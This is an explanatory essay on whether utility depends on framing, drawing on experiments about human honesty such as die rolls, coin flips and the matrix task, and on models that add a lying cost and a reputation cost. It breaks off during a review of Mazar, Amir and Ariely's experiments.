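# Does utility change with framing? Evidence from experiments on honesty

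## Preferences, utility and the experiments that measure honesty

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use it to explain and predict choices. In its standard form, the numbers depend only on outcomes, not on how the outcomes are worded. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in wording while the outcomes stay the same, so framing effects are evidence against the standard form. Experiments on honesty are one place to look for them. People in these experiments can earn money by lying, but many choose not to, and how many seems to depend on the setting. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pools 565 of these experiments, covering about 44,000 choices.

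Suppose a woman flips a coin in private and reports how it landed. Her payment can be described in two ways. In the bonus version, she gets $5 for showing up and another $5 if she reports heads. In the deduction version, she starts with $10 and loses $5 if she reports tails. Either way, she leaves with $10 if she reports heads and $5 if she reports tails.

Suppose the coin landed tails. She can tell the truth and leave with $5, or lie and leave with $10. If she cares only about her final payment, she lies in both versions. If lying bothers her too, let u be the utility she gets from money and c the utility she loses by reporting something false. She lies when u($10) − c is greater than u($5). This inequality is the same in the bonus and deduction versions, so she has to make the same choice in both unless the two sides are exactly equal. Apart from that case, no single pair of u and c would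 fit her if she told the truth in the bonus version and lied to avoid the deduction. She might give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, but then her utility depends on where she started as well as where she ends up, so it is not a function of final payments alone.

### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring B to A as finding B more desirable or more choice-worthy than A. A person's preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person ranks one at least as high as the other, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. For a finite list of options, a utility function exists exactly when both conditions hold, because the options can then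 be put in order and numbered. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same ranking as 1, 2, 300.

Both transitivity and completeness can be disputed. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C back for A. She ends up with A again but has less money, even though she agreed to every trade. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that a reasonable person must have a view. Similarly, a person may want $10 more than $5, and want to tell the truth more than to lie, but have no settled opinion on whether $5 is worth a lie.

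A bare ranking also leaves out strength. It can show that the woman would rather lie than give up $5, but not whether the decision was close. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get strength of preference out of gambles. Their theorem takes a person's preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and asks four things of them. They must be complete and transitive. They must satisfy continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mix of chances of A and C is exactly as good as B. And they must satisfy independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. When all four conditions hold, and only then, there are utilities for the outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected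 utility:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome O.

The coin shows what this buys. Say the woman ranks an honest $5 lowest, $10 gained by lying in the middle and an honest $10 at the top. Give the bottom outcome 0 and the top outcome 1. Now look for the lottery between the top and the bottom that she finds exactly as good as $10 with a lie attached. If that lottery has a 60% chance of the honest $10, the lie-tainted $10 has a utility of 0.6, and lying costs her 0.4 of the distance between an honest $5 and an honest $10. (The 0 and the 1 were free choices, which limits what the 0.4 can mean.)

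Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include a 66% chance of $2,400. If that is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people now choose the $2,500 gamble. Under independence, changing the part that both options share should not change which one people prefer. The French economist Maurice Allais published this kind of example in 1953, and theorists have since built models of choice without the axiom.

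All of this assumes that we can find out what a person prefers. A method popular among economists, revealed preference, infers the ranking from the person's choices. If she took A when she could have had B, she ranks A at least as high as B. This approach makes completeness automatic, since people faced with a choice end up choosing something. Utility is then a summary of the choices and need not be anything the person feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think instead that a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, though the economists' approach has recent defenders. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, describes a related disagreement about theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. One can take utility as basic and let it determine what to prefer, or take preferences as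 basic and derive the utility from them.

The split has practical consequences for research on honesty. A researcher who could see the coin and saw the woman report tails truthfully would know that she chose an honest $5 over a dishonest $10, but not why. She may hate lying, she may suspect that someone will find her out, or she may not have thought of lying at all. Her choice fits all three explanations, but only the first involves a lying cost. Gerlach and colleagues take the third seriously, since in most of these experiments nobody points out the opportunity to lie.

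### Wording, method and setting

The axioms above assume that an option remains the same option when somebody describes it differently. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this assumption invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and observe that decision theorists rarely state it as an axiom because it seems too basic. Later writers call it description invariance, meaning that the wording of a choice should not affect the preference.

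Their first example comes from a 1982 study of medical choices. Respondents read statistics on two treatments for lung cancer and said which they would choose. Some read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, while others read that 10 of 100 die during it. The figures for later periods differed in the same way. Among those who read survival figures, 18% chose radiation, which nobody dies from during treatment, compared with 44% of those who read mortality figures. The framing affected experienced physicians at least as much as clinic patients.

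Tversky and Kahneman argue that the theory cannot be patched for this failure of invariance as it was for Allais's violations of independence. A theory without independence still gives each lottery a place in the ranking, but without invariance the same treatment can have two places, depending on how the leaflet describes it.

Much of the later argument depends on who decides whether two descriptions are of the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman leave this to the decision maker, who must agree on reflection that the versions are equivalent. The woman with the coin may not agree. She may feel that losing $5 she already had is different from failing to win $5, even though she ends up with the same amount of money. The philosopher John Broome argues more generally that if the context changes how a person perceives an option, the option's description should include that change, and that otherwise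 the context should not alter the ranking. Under this rule, choices that seem to change with framing can count as consistent, but inconsistency becomes much harder to detect.

Procedure invariance is the matching assumption about how researchers ask. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, define it as the requirement that strategically equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same order. If the woman says the least she would lie for is $4, she should accept an offer of $5 to lie. The standard counterexample involves gambles. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic describes visitors to a Las Vegas casino who chose between a likely modest win and an unlikely large one, and later named a selling price for each. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% put the higher price on the other bet. In Slovic's view, a person's preferences must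 be stable across both descriptions and methods to be represented as maximising utility.

Many experiments that are easily mistaken for tests of framing change something other than the wording. If the woman's extra $5 now comes out of another participant's pay, the outcome is different, and a stable utility function can include the other person's money. If a researcher stands beside her, her payments are the same, but a lie could now lower someone's opinion of her, and a stable utility function can include that too. If she lies in private but tells the truth when watched, her behaviour depends on context but does not violate description invariance.

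Tastes can also change permanently. A participant might come back in a year minding lies less. That would be a new utility function, and it should affect her choices under both the bonus wording and the deduction wording. Experimenters can keep such changes from biasing a framing test by randomly assigning people to the two wordings on the same day, so that any change in taste affects both groups equally.

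### The die and the coin

In *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), students in Zurich rolled a die in private and typed in the first number they got. They earned the number they reported in Swiss francs (then worth about 80 cents each), except that a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to keep rolling, officially to check that the die was fair, but actually so that the face showing at the end would not reveal the first roll.

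The die-roll task cannot show that any one person lied, since a student who claims 5 francs may well have rolled a 5. It can reveal lying across a group, because honest reports would put about a sixth of people on each payoff. Of 389 first-time participants, 6.4% claimed nothing and 35% claimed 5 francs. If nobody lies to their own disadvantage, everyone who claimed nothing was honest. Honest people roll a 6, which pays nothing, one time in six, so the honest share of the group is about six times 6.4%, or 39%. (If a few people falsely claimed nothing, the true share is lower.) Claims of 5 francs were about 18 percentage points above a sixth. That excess comes from the five-sixths of people who rolled something else, so multiplying it by 6/5 puts the share who lied to get the maximum payoff at 22% at most. Another 27% claimed 4 francs, also well over a sixth, so some people lied but claimed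 a franc less than the maximum.

Two variants that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran illustrate the distinctions above. In one, whatever the roller didn't claim out of 5 francs went to another student, which changed the outcomes. In the other, students took coins from an envelope and dropped the rest in a box by the door, so nobody could trace a claim to a person. This changed what an observer could learn. Neither variant shifted reports significantly, but even a large shift would not have violated description invariance, because both variants changed more than the description.

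Among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. Their taste for honesty may have faded, but beliefs about what other people report had apparently changed too. When the researchers asked a separate group to guess what others report, those who had taken part before expected 48% of people to claim the full 5 francs, while newcomers expected 28%. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from the reports alone.

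The coin-flip version replaces the die with a coin and pays for one side only. Say 1,000 people flip a fair coin and 600 report the winning side. About 500 of them really lost. If no winner reports a loss, the 100 surplus wins came from losers, and 100 out of 500 is 20%. More generally, let h be the share of people who report a win and q the share of losers who lie. Half the group wins honestly, and a share q of the other half joins them:

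h = 1/2 + q/2, so q = 2h − 1.

If h is 60%, q is 20%. Only a tenth of the whole group lied, but because losing was random, 20% is also the best estimate of the share of winners who would have lied if they had lost. For a fair coin, the index that Gerlach and colleagues use to compare tasks is also 20%. It divides the excess of reported wins over the share expected from honest reports (10 percentage points) by the largest possible excess (50 points).

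The formula holds only if no winners report a loss. If a share d of them did, perhaps to look credible, q would be 2h − 1 + d, so the simple version would understate the lying. Small samples are probably a bigger problem in practice. With 100 people instead of 1,000, the standard error on that 20% is about 10 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no lying to nearly 40%. Chance can even push the estimate below zero. Coin flips also can't detect the partial lying seen in dice experiments, because a loser who lies has to claim the whole prize.

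We can learn almost nothing about a person's honesty from one reported coin flip, but we can learn more from many. Ten wins in ten honest flips happen about once in a thousand tries, so someone who reports ten is very probably lying. Someone who reports seven is much harder to judge, because an honest person gets seven or more about 17% of the time. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond built a website around the data they pooled in *Preferences for Truth-telling*. It covers many experiments with repeated flips, in which fewer than one participant in twenty reported the winning side every time. This puts an upper limit on how common the shameless type is in these experiments, but we can't tell from it which of the other participants were honest and which lied occasionally.

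### Puzzles and messages

The matrix task, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely introduced in 2008, relies on skill rather than luck. Each matrix contains twelve numbers, such as 4.56, and participants look for the two that add up to exactly 10. When time runs out, they count the matrices they solved and pay themselves accordingly. In the simpler design, the experimenter marks the work of a randomly chosen control group and compares its average score with the average that the self-markers report. If the control group solves five on average and the self-markers report six, the difference measures how much the self-markers inflated their scores as a group, but it doesn't show who did so. In the other design, a hidden code links each person's worksheet to the score they reported, so the researcher can compare each person's actual and reported scores.

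The matrix task partly provides the individual measure that the die and the coin lack, but a wrong score is not always a lie. Gerlach and colleagues note that people may miscount or believe they solved a matrix when they didn't. They may also inflate a score to seem clever, a motive that hardly arises with a die. And a perfect score looks suspicious, whereas a top roll is as likely as any other.

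In the sender-receiver game, the victim of a lie is another player. The sender knows how much each of two options pays each player. She tells the receiver which option will earn him more, and he picks one without seeing the payoffs. Usually one player's gain is the other's loss, so the sender earns more by misleading the receiver if he trusts her. The researcher knows the payoffs and sees each message, and so knows for certain which senders sent a false one.

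A researcher who sees only whether a message is true or false cannot separate the sender's aversion to lying from her beliefs about the receiver or her kindness. Matthias Sutter found in 2009 that some senders tell the truth in order to mislead, because they expect the receiver to do the opposite of what they recommend. They still count as honest in the game. Other senders may tell the truth to spare the receiver a loss, without having any particular feeling about lies.

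In *Measuring lying aversion*, Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013) designed a game to remove the sender's need to guess what the receiver will do. The sender learns a number from 1 to 6 and reports a number, r, to the receiver. She earns 10 + 2r whatever he does. He earns 10 if he follows a true message, 0 if he follows a false one and 3 if he ignores the message. Thirty-six senders played 24 rounds, and in each round they stated in advance what they would report for every possible number, which gives a detailed record of each person's choices. Five senders told the truth every time, and another five exaggerated whenever the number was below 6. Most of the rest tried different patterns, at least early on.

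The receiver's loss is still part of the decision, so the design does not isolate a pure dislike of lying. Senders also know that the researcher can see every lie, and Gneezy and colleagues accept that this may make people behave better than they would in private. But a researcher cannot tell whether a particular person lied without observing them.

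## The view that lying carries a stable cost

A person who gives up $5 to avoid lying about a coin may value honesty more than the $5. If so, a single utility function that includes both honesty and money can explain her behaviour. She trades one against the other as she would any two things she wants. The setting can still affect what she does by changing how much a lie earns or how likely other people are to suspect it, but it doesn't change how much she minds lying or being suspected.

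This view extends an economic account of wrongdoing that seems at first to leave no room for honesty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what she could get by using her time and resources in other ways. Suppose the offence brings her Y, the authorities convict her with probability p, and the punishment is as bad for her as losing f. The expected utility of the offence is

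EU = p × u(Y − f) + (1 − p) × u(Y).

Raising p or f lowers this number, so fewer people offend. Becker thought criminals have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different benefits and costs, so economists did not need special theories of psychological inadequacy or inherited traits.

In the die-roll task nobody can prove that a particular person lied, so p is zero and the formula reduces to u(Y). If Y is only money, everyone should report the number that pays the most. According to Abeler and colleagues, economists have assumed for decades that people will misreport private information whenever it pays.

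In Becker's model, the income from an offence, Y, includes psychic income as well as money, and people differ in their willingness to break the law. Someone who feels bad about lying has a lower Y and may stay honest even when p, the probability of being caught, is zero. So people who tell the truth when nobody can catch them must care about something besides money, but they may still be maximising utility.

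However, adding a dislike of lying to the utility function explains little by itself, because an economist could account for any behaviour by adding a taste for it. A lying cost explains much only if the same cost accounts for what people do in many settings, including some that nobody had in mind when they proposed it.

### Reports in 90 studies

The largest body of evidence is the set of experiments that Abeler and colleagues pooled: 90 studies with 429 treatments (a treatment is one version of an experiment) and about 44,000 participants in 47 countries. These are die rolls, coin flips and similar tasks, played for very different sums, so the researchers put every report on a common scale. The lowest-paying report scores −1, the highest-paying scores +1, and a group of honest people averages 0. For a die that pays its face in dollars, the conversion is

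standardised report = (report − 3.5) / 2.5.

The average was 0.234, where 1 would mean that everyone lied as much as possible. On the dollar die, that corresponds to an average claim of about $4.10. Honest people would average $3.50, and people who lied as much as possible would all claim $6. People therefore took about 60 cents of the $2.50 that lying could have added, or roughly a quarter.

An average of 0.234 could come from a group in which 23% claim a 6 whatever they roll and everyone else tells the truth. It could also come from a group in which 70% of those who roll below a 6 add one dollar to their claim, so that most people lie, but only by a small amount. The average therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of people are honest. To tell such groups apart, we need to know how often people make each report.

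Four regularities run through the pooled data. The most basic is that reports fall well short of the maximum nearly everywhere. Even in the countries with the most lying, the average standardised report is only about 0.5. It also doesn't drift upward when participants report again and again, up to 60 times in some experiments. (The returning students in Zurich, who claimed more the second time, seem to be an exception.)

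The average and spread of reports also change little with the size of the prize, across studies in which the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. This is a problem for the simplest version of the stable-cost view, since a lying cost fixed in dollars should deter fewer people as the prize grows. But the studies with large prizes may also differ in other ways, so experiments that vary the stakes directly are a better test.

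The other two regularities concern which numbers people report. First, in almost every experiment, every possible report appears, including the one that pays the least, and better-paying reports are generally more common. Second, reports just below the top are more common than they would be if everyone were honest. In nearly all the experiments with a six-sided die, more than a sixth of participants claim the second-highest payoff, so the partial lying in Zurich was not unusual.

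Average reports differ slightly between groups of people. For example, women's reports are 0.06 lower than men's on the standardised scale. Such differences are consistent with a stable lying cost, because the view requires only that each person's cost stay the same across settings, not that everyone have the same cost.

### Four tests of the explanations

Many explanations fit the pooled data. People may dislike lying itself, and dislike big lies more than small ones, which would explain why some stop short of claiming the maximum. They may also want to behave as others do, feel uncomfortable earning more than other participants, or worry about looking greedy or dishonest. Abeler and colleagues turned a wide range of these explanations into formal models, worked out where their predictions differed, and tested those predictions in new experiments with more than 1,600 people.

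The researchers first varied the odds of drawing a high-paying rather than a low-paying outcome. The chance of a high draw was 10% in one treatment and 60% in another. If a person cares only about the gap between her own draw and her own report, then after a low draw she should be as willing to lie in one treatment as in the other.

The odds do matter to a person who dislikes suspicion. Let p now be the share of people who really draw high, and q the share of low-drawers who lie. If nobody with a high draw reports low, the probability that a given high report is a lie is

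(1 − p)q / [p + (1 − p)q].

Suppose 40% of people who draw low claim a high draw. If 10% of all draws are high, 78% of the people claiming a high draw are lying, compared with 21% if 60% of draws are high. A high claim is therefore much less suspicious when high draws are common, and people who drew low did lie more in that case. This is evidence against every model in which the cost of a lie depends only on the truth and the report, including models in which the cost grows with the size of the lie.

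The researchers also tested conformity by using suggested figures to raise or lower participants' expectations of how many others would report the high outcome. People who want to fit in should claim more when they think others are claiming more. The figures changed expectations but did not clearly change reports, which is evidence against conformity as a main motive. This also makes it a little less likely that changed beliefs explain the higher claims of the returning students in Zurich, though the two groups and their expectations differed. The result is harder to interpret for people who worry about their reputation. They should become more wary of making a high report if they think the researcher now finds it more suspicious, but a participant can revise her own guess about other people without revising her view of what the researcher believes.

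Abeler and colleagues then let the researcher see what each participant had drawn, but still paid participants according to their reports. People lied less when the researcher could see the draw. Neither a purely private dislike of lying nor a dislike of out-earning other people explains this difference, since both should work the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

Because the draws were observable, researchers could also check whether people claimed less than they had drawn. Hardly anyone did, although someone who wants to seem modest or dislikes being ahead of others has a reason to. In a die-roll experiment that combined low and high stakes, however, a substantial fraction of participants under-reported when the stakes were low, apparently giving up a little money to look honest.

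Two models passed all four tests. Both include a direct cost of lying and a concern for reputation. In one, a person cares how likely observers think it is that she lied this time, while in the other she cares about being seen as someone who finds lying easy. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people here mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

### A lying cost and a reputation cost

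The surviving model in which people mind suspicion about the present report has a simple linear version:

utility = payment − c (if the report is false) − g × (probability that this report is a lie).

Here c is the lying cost, in dollars. The reputation cost is g times the probability an observer would assign to her having lied if he knew how often people make each report truthfully and falsely, but couldn't see her draw. So g is the reputation cost she would bear if everyone were certain she had lied. Honest people bear the reputation cost too, because an observer can't tell someone who rolled a 6 from someone who falsely reported one.

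Take an invented case. A die pays its face in dollars, and c is 1.5. Half of all reported sixes are lies, a fifth of reported fives are lies, and nobody lies by claiming a lower number. A woman rolls a 2. If she says so, she gets 2. If she claims a 6, she gets 6 − 1.5 − 0.5g. A 5 is worth 5 − 1.5 − 0.2g to her, and a 4 is worth 4 − 1.5, since nobody suspects a 4. Her best report depends on how much she minds suspicion:

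| Report after rolling a 2 | Utility if g = 3 | Utility if g = 4 | Utility if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the truth) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

After rolling a 2, she claims a 6 when g is 3 (though only just), a 5 when g is 4, and a 4 when g is 6. Caring more about her reputation makes her lie smaller but doesn't stop her from lying. If she had rolled a 4 instead, she would have told the truth in all three cases. With g at 4, for example, honesty is worth 4.0 to her, compared with 2.7 for claiming a 5 and 2.5 for claiming a 6. If she lied about the 2 on Monday and told the truth about the 4 on Tuesday, it would be because she had less to gain from lying on Tuesday, though an observer might think that her attitude to lying had changed.

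The shares of liars in this example are assumptions, though not wildly unrealistic ones. If everyone who rolled a 5 or a 6 reported it truthfully, about a third of people would claim a 6 and a fifth would claim a 5. But people's behaviour determines the shares. If many people have g at 6 and roll a 2, they will start claiming fours, and a 4 will then become suspicious. Each person's best report depends on how often others lie, and the others face the same calculation. In equilibrium, everyone's best choice given the shares of liars reproduces those shares.

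A simpler invented population shows how much this matters. People play for an extra $5, and those who lose can lie to get it. Their lying costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and g is $4 for everyone. If L is the probability that a reported win is a lie, a loser lies when c is below 5 − 4L, so the share of losers who lie is (5 − 4L)/10. That share in turn determines L, through the formula for a high report given above. Solving the two equations together gives the first two rows of this table:

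| Setting | Probability that a false win looks like a lie | Share of losers who lie |
|---|---|---|
| Private draw, 10% chance of winning | 67% | 23% |
| Private draw, 60% chance of winning | 22% | 41% |
| The researcher sees the draw | 100% | 10% |
| Nobody can link a report to a person | Does not matter | 50% |

The share of losers who lie ranges from 10% to 50% across the four rows, even though everyone's preferences are the same in each. This is the best argument for the stable-cost view. A researcher who saw only the last column might conclude that these people have no settled attitude to honesty, but the only thing that changed was what a lie would reveal about them. Abeler and colleagues also calibrated a linear version of the model to real data and found that it could reproduce the main patterns in the pooled studies and in their own experiments.

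Other economists arrived at much the same model by different routes. *Disguising Lies* (Khalmetski and Sliwka, 2019) models people who have a fixed lying cost and dislike looking like liars. In equilibrium, those with low lying costs spread their lies at random over a set of the highest reports, which matches what experimenters see. If they all claimed the top number, it would look so suspicious that the next one down would be more attractive. Stronger concern about image widens the range of lies. A higher fixed cost narrows it, because fewer people lie and the top reports stay more credible.

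### Why people tell small lies

Partial lying is the hardest pattern to explain with a plain lying cost. People may lie partially because a small lie feels less wrong than a big one, or because it feels just as wrong but looks less suspicious. Both explanations predict that when nobody can see the true outcome, some people will claim a 5 when they could have claimed a 6.

*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) distinguishes three measures of a lie's size: the money it brings in, the distance between the true number and the reported one, and how unlikely the reported outcome was beforehand. A lie can be large on one measure and small on another. Participants saw a number from 1 to 10 and earned more for reporting a higher one. In one version, they clicked a box on a computer screen to reveal the number, and the researchers could later check what it was.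 In another, they took a slip of paper from an envelope, and only they knew the number on it.

The most common lie was to claim the highest number, but some liars claimed less. Partial lying was more frequent when the researchers could not observe the number, as the suspicion story predicts. If the researcher can look up the true number, reporting a 9 instead of a 3 is as obviously a lie as reporting a 10. The smaller lie does no more to protect the participant's reputation, so she may as well take the larger payment. In the linear model, nobody who lies under observation should claim less than the highest number. If people told partial lies only because of conscience, those lies should be just as attractive under observation, because the distance between the truth and the report is the same.

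Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel also made the highest number rarer, and partial lying increased. This too is easier to explain by fear of being suspected than by conscience, since a claim to a rare outcome is harder to believe but no further from the truth. Along with the experiment in which Abeler and colleagues varied the share of high draws, this result is some of the better evidence that people consider the odds when deciding how much to lie.

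The exact form of the reputation cost is still open. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), in *Lies in disguise – A theoretical analysis of cheating*, propose that people suffer in proportion to how much others think they have cheated. Being suspected of adding $4 is then worse than being suspected of adding $1, even if the suspicion is equally strong. This dislike of being seen to cheat is enough for their model to produce a mixture of honest people, full liars and partial liars. One difficulty is that when draws are private, observers can react only to the report, so a reported 6 earns the same money and the same suspicion whether or not it is true. A person who rolled a 2 would therefore rank all the reports in the same way as an otherwise identical person who rolled a 6, and the two could behave differently only if they were indifferent between some of the reports. Adding even a small cost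 for the lie itself would break such ties in favour of the truth.

Fries (2023), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, builds a model closer to the other explanation that the four tests did not rule out, in which people want to look like a certain kind of person. In this model, some lies carry more stigma than others. Lying to gain $1, for instance, might suggest a weaker conscience than lying to gain $5, because the liar was willing to lie for less. Partial lying in earlier experiments once seemed to need a special explanation, but several models, including Fries's, can now explain it.

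### Whether the cost is really stable

The best-supported finding is that people often don't lie for money even when they run no risk of punishment, and that they lie less when a lie would be easier to recognise. A utility function that includes money, a lying cost and a reputation cost explains this better than one that includes only money. But the view also claims that a person's lying and reputation costs stay the same across situations, and most of this evidence cannot establish that.

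Nearly all the data describe groups, so they don't show whether each person's lying cost is stable. Suppose that in experiment after experiment, a fifth of the people who lose a coin flip report a win. A fixed fifth of the population may have low lying costs, or everyone may lie one time in five, depending on their mood or on whether the idea occurs to them. Both populations would produce the same stable group average, but only the first consists of people with the stable lying costs that the model assumes. Experiments with repeated flips rule out the most extreme versions of the first explanation, because so few participants always report a win, but they don't show that each person's cost stays the same from one task to another. To test that, researchers have to measure the same person's lying cost more than once.

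Abeler and colleagues chose among the models by eliminating those that made false predictions. This also limits their conclusions, because it can't rule out a model that nobody had written down yet, such as Fries's. Gerlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some participants never think of lying. This could easily be mistaken for a high lying cost, since a participant who never considers a false report behaves just like one with an enormous c. Yet a remark that made her think of it could lead her to lie at once, and it would be strange to describe that as a fall in how much she minds lying. The downward lies at low stakes are a more direct problem, because they fit the general idea that people will pay to look honest, but not the precise way the leading models describe the concern for reputation.

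The reputation cost complicates the view more deeply because it makes utility depend on what other people would infer. A claim of $6 that observers believe and a claim of $6 that they doubt are now different options with different utilities, though the payment is the same. This is coherent, and psychological game theory studies cases in which people care about beliefs as well as outcomes. John Broome would also allow that one can always include the observers' suspicion in the description of the option.

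But it becomes harder to say what would count against the view. Suppose people lie more to avoid a $5 deduction than to earn a $5 bonus. With c and g fixed and the probability of suspicion unchanged, this cannot happen in the model. A defender could reply that the deduction wording changed what participants thought an observer would infer, and so changed the reputation cost. That may be correct, but it can't be tested unless someone measures those beliefs separately. In most of the experiments, economists calculate the probability of suspicion from the model, assuming that participants are in equilibrium and have worked it out too. Few students rolling a die are likely to do this, although they may well have a rough sense that reporting a 6 looks suspicious.

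The envelope variant of the original die-roll experiment fits the idea of a reputation cost badly. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi made claims untraceable in this variant, so no individual's reputation was at stake. In the invented population above, a change like this raises lying to 50%, and partial lying should disappear because nobody gains by looking modest. Yet reports in the experiment did not change significantly. The students may not have trusted the arrangement, or the effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

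People may instead care about how they appear to themselves, as is often suggested, but this doesn't help the model explain partial lying. A person knows whether she has lied, so to her the probability that a false report is a lie is always 1, whether she reports a 5 or a 6. Then g just adds to c and gives her no reason to stop at 5. For self-image to explain partial lying, she would have to hide the lie from herself or judge herself less harshly for a small lie. In the second case, the size of the lie would matter to her conscience after all.

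## The view that the situation sets the cost of lying

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, argue that people can profit from small lies without having to think of themselves as liars. In their theory, called self-concept maintenance, most people want money and also want to believe that they are honest. Cheating a lot would force them to give up that belief, but cheating a little would not, so they cheat as much as they can without thinking any worse of themselves. That amount depends on the situation, so the same lie may badly damage a person's self-image in one setting and barely affect it in another.

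People can move the limit by relabelling what they do, though some acts are harder to relabel than others. It is easier to take a ten-cent pencil from a friend than to take ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one, because friends often borrow pencils and taking the money is harder to describe as something so innocent. Relabelling also stops working when the lie gets big enough. Everyone knows that cheating is wrong, but people don't always think about this while they are cheating. When they do, they judge themselves more strictly and so cheat less.

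Mazar and colleagues accept that an economist could add the value of feeling honest to the utility function as one more term. However, they think that "it probably cannot be manifested as a simple constant", because the damage to a person's self-image depends on the act, its symbolic value, its context and how easily she can reinterpret it. In symbols, the lying cost c becomes c(f), where f is the situation. The woman whose coin landed tails now lies when

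u($10) − c(f) > u($5).

Suppose her utility from money is the number of dollars, and c(f) is normally 4 but rises to 6 when something has just reminded her of her principles. She lies for the extra $5 on an ordinary day and tells the truth after the reminder, so no single value of c fits both choices. The situation f includes the wording of the choice and anything else that changes how the lie looks to the person telling it.

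The theory also predicts how much people cheat. Suppose someone can claim x more puzzles than she solved, at w dollars each. A simple way to write her utility from cheating is

utility = w × x − c(x, f),

where c(x, f) is zero up to a threshold T(f) and very large above it. She then overclaims by exactly T(f), whatever w is. If her threshold is two puzzles, she claims two extra at 50 cents each and two extra at $2 each. Reminders lower the threshold and easy relabelling raises it. (Mazar and her co-authors expect that a large enough reward would tempt people past any threshold, so "very large" is a simplification.)

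### The six experiments

The first five experiments compare self-reported and checked scores on the matrix task, which has 20 matrices. The first three contain the main evidence that the situation matters.

In the first experiment, 229 students spent two minutes writing down either ten books they had read in high school or as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. They then worked on the matrices for four minutes, knowing that two randomly chosen participants would earn $10 for each matrix they solved. In the second, some of the 207 students signed a statement on the test sheet that the survey fell under their university's honour system. Neither university, MIT or Yale, had an honour code at the time, so the signature carried no threat of punishment. In the third, one group of the 450 students claimed a token for each matrix and exchanged the tokens for 50 cents each a few seconds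 later.

| What the researchers changed | Score when an experimenter checked | Self-reported score | Self-reported score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the Ten Commandments instead of books | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Signing an honour code | 3.3 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Claiming tokens instead of money | 3.5 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

The two reminders apparently eliminated cheating, while the tokens more than doubled it. Participants remembered 4.3 commandments on average, and those who remembered more did not claim significantly fewer matrices. Mazar and colleagues infer that thinking about morality, rather than being religious, made people honest. The honour code also worked at a university that already had a strict one, which suggests that the reminder mattered more than any penalty.

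The second experiment also varied the pay. Students who could cheat without signing anything overclaimed by 2.8 matrices at 50 cents each and by 1.7 at $2 each, a difference that could be due to chance. The two figures should be equal if the threshold were a fixed number of matrices, and the first should be four times the second if it were a fixed sum of money. The result lies in between, and Mazar and her co-authors suggest that both the number of false claims and the money make a lie harder to excuse.

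Tokens come closest to a test of framing, since each was worth 50 cents and participants held it only briefly. But the increase in cheating does not look much like the effect of a slightly higher threshold. In the token group, 24 people cheated by the maximum amount, compared with 5 of the 791 people who could cheat elsewhere in the six experiments. If the third experiment's groups were equal in size, those 24 were about 16% of the token group, and roughly two-thirds of the increase would disappear if they had claimed 6.2 matrices, the average without tokens. The theory is about people who cheat a little so that they can still feel honest, and it is hard to see how someone who claims to have solved every puzzle could feel that way. Mazar and her co-authors themselves suggest that tokens freed some people from their morality altogether.

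The remaining experiments test the theory's account of self-image and some rival explanations. In the fourth, 44 students did the matrix task, and those who could cheat claimed 6.7 matrices, compared with 4.2 for the others. All the students then rated their own honesty and predicted their score on a second round in which nobody could cheat. Both groups predicted 6.3, so the cheaters apparently knew that their first score was inflated. Yet they rated their honesty at 79 out of 100, not significantly below the other group's 85. A separate group of students guessed, on average, that a cheater would rate himself at 32. But with only about 22 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in self-image.

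The fifth experiment tests whether people copy others or cheat only as much as they think they can get away with. The researchers told some of the 108 participants that the average student solves four matrices, which was true, and told the rest that the average was eight. Participants who could cheat claimed an average of 4.5 matrices when told four and 4.8 when told eight, a difference well within chance. The result is also weak evidence against a reputation cost, because a claim of seven looks less suspicious if the average is eight. However, each group had only about 27 people.

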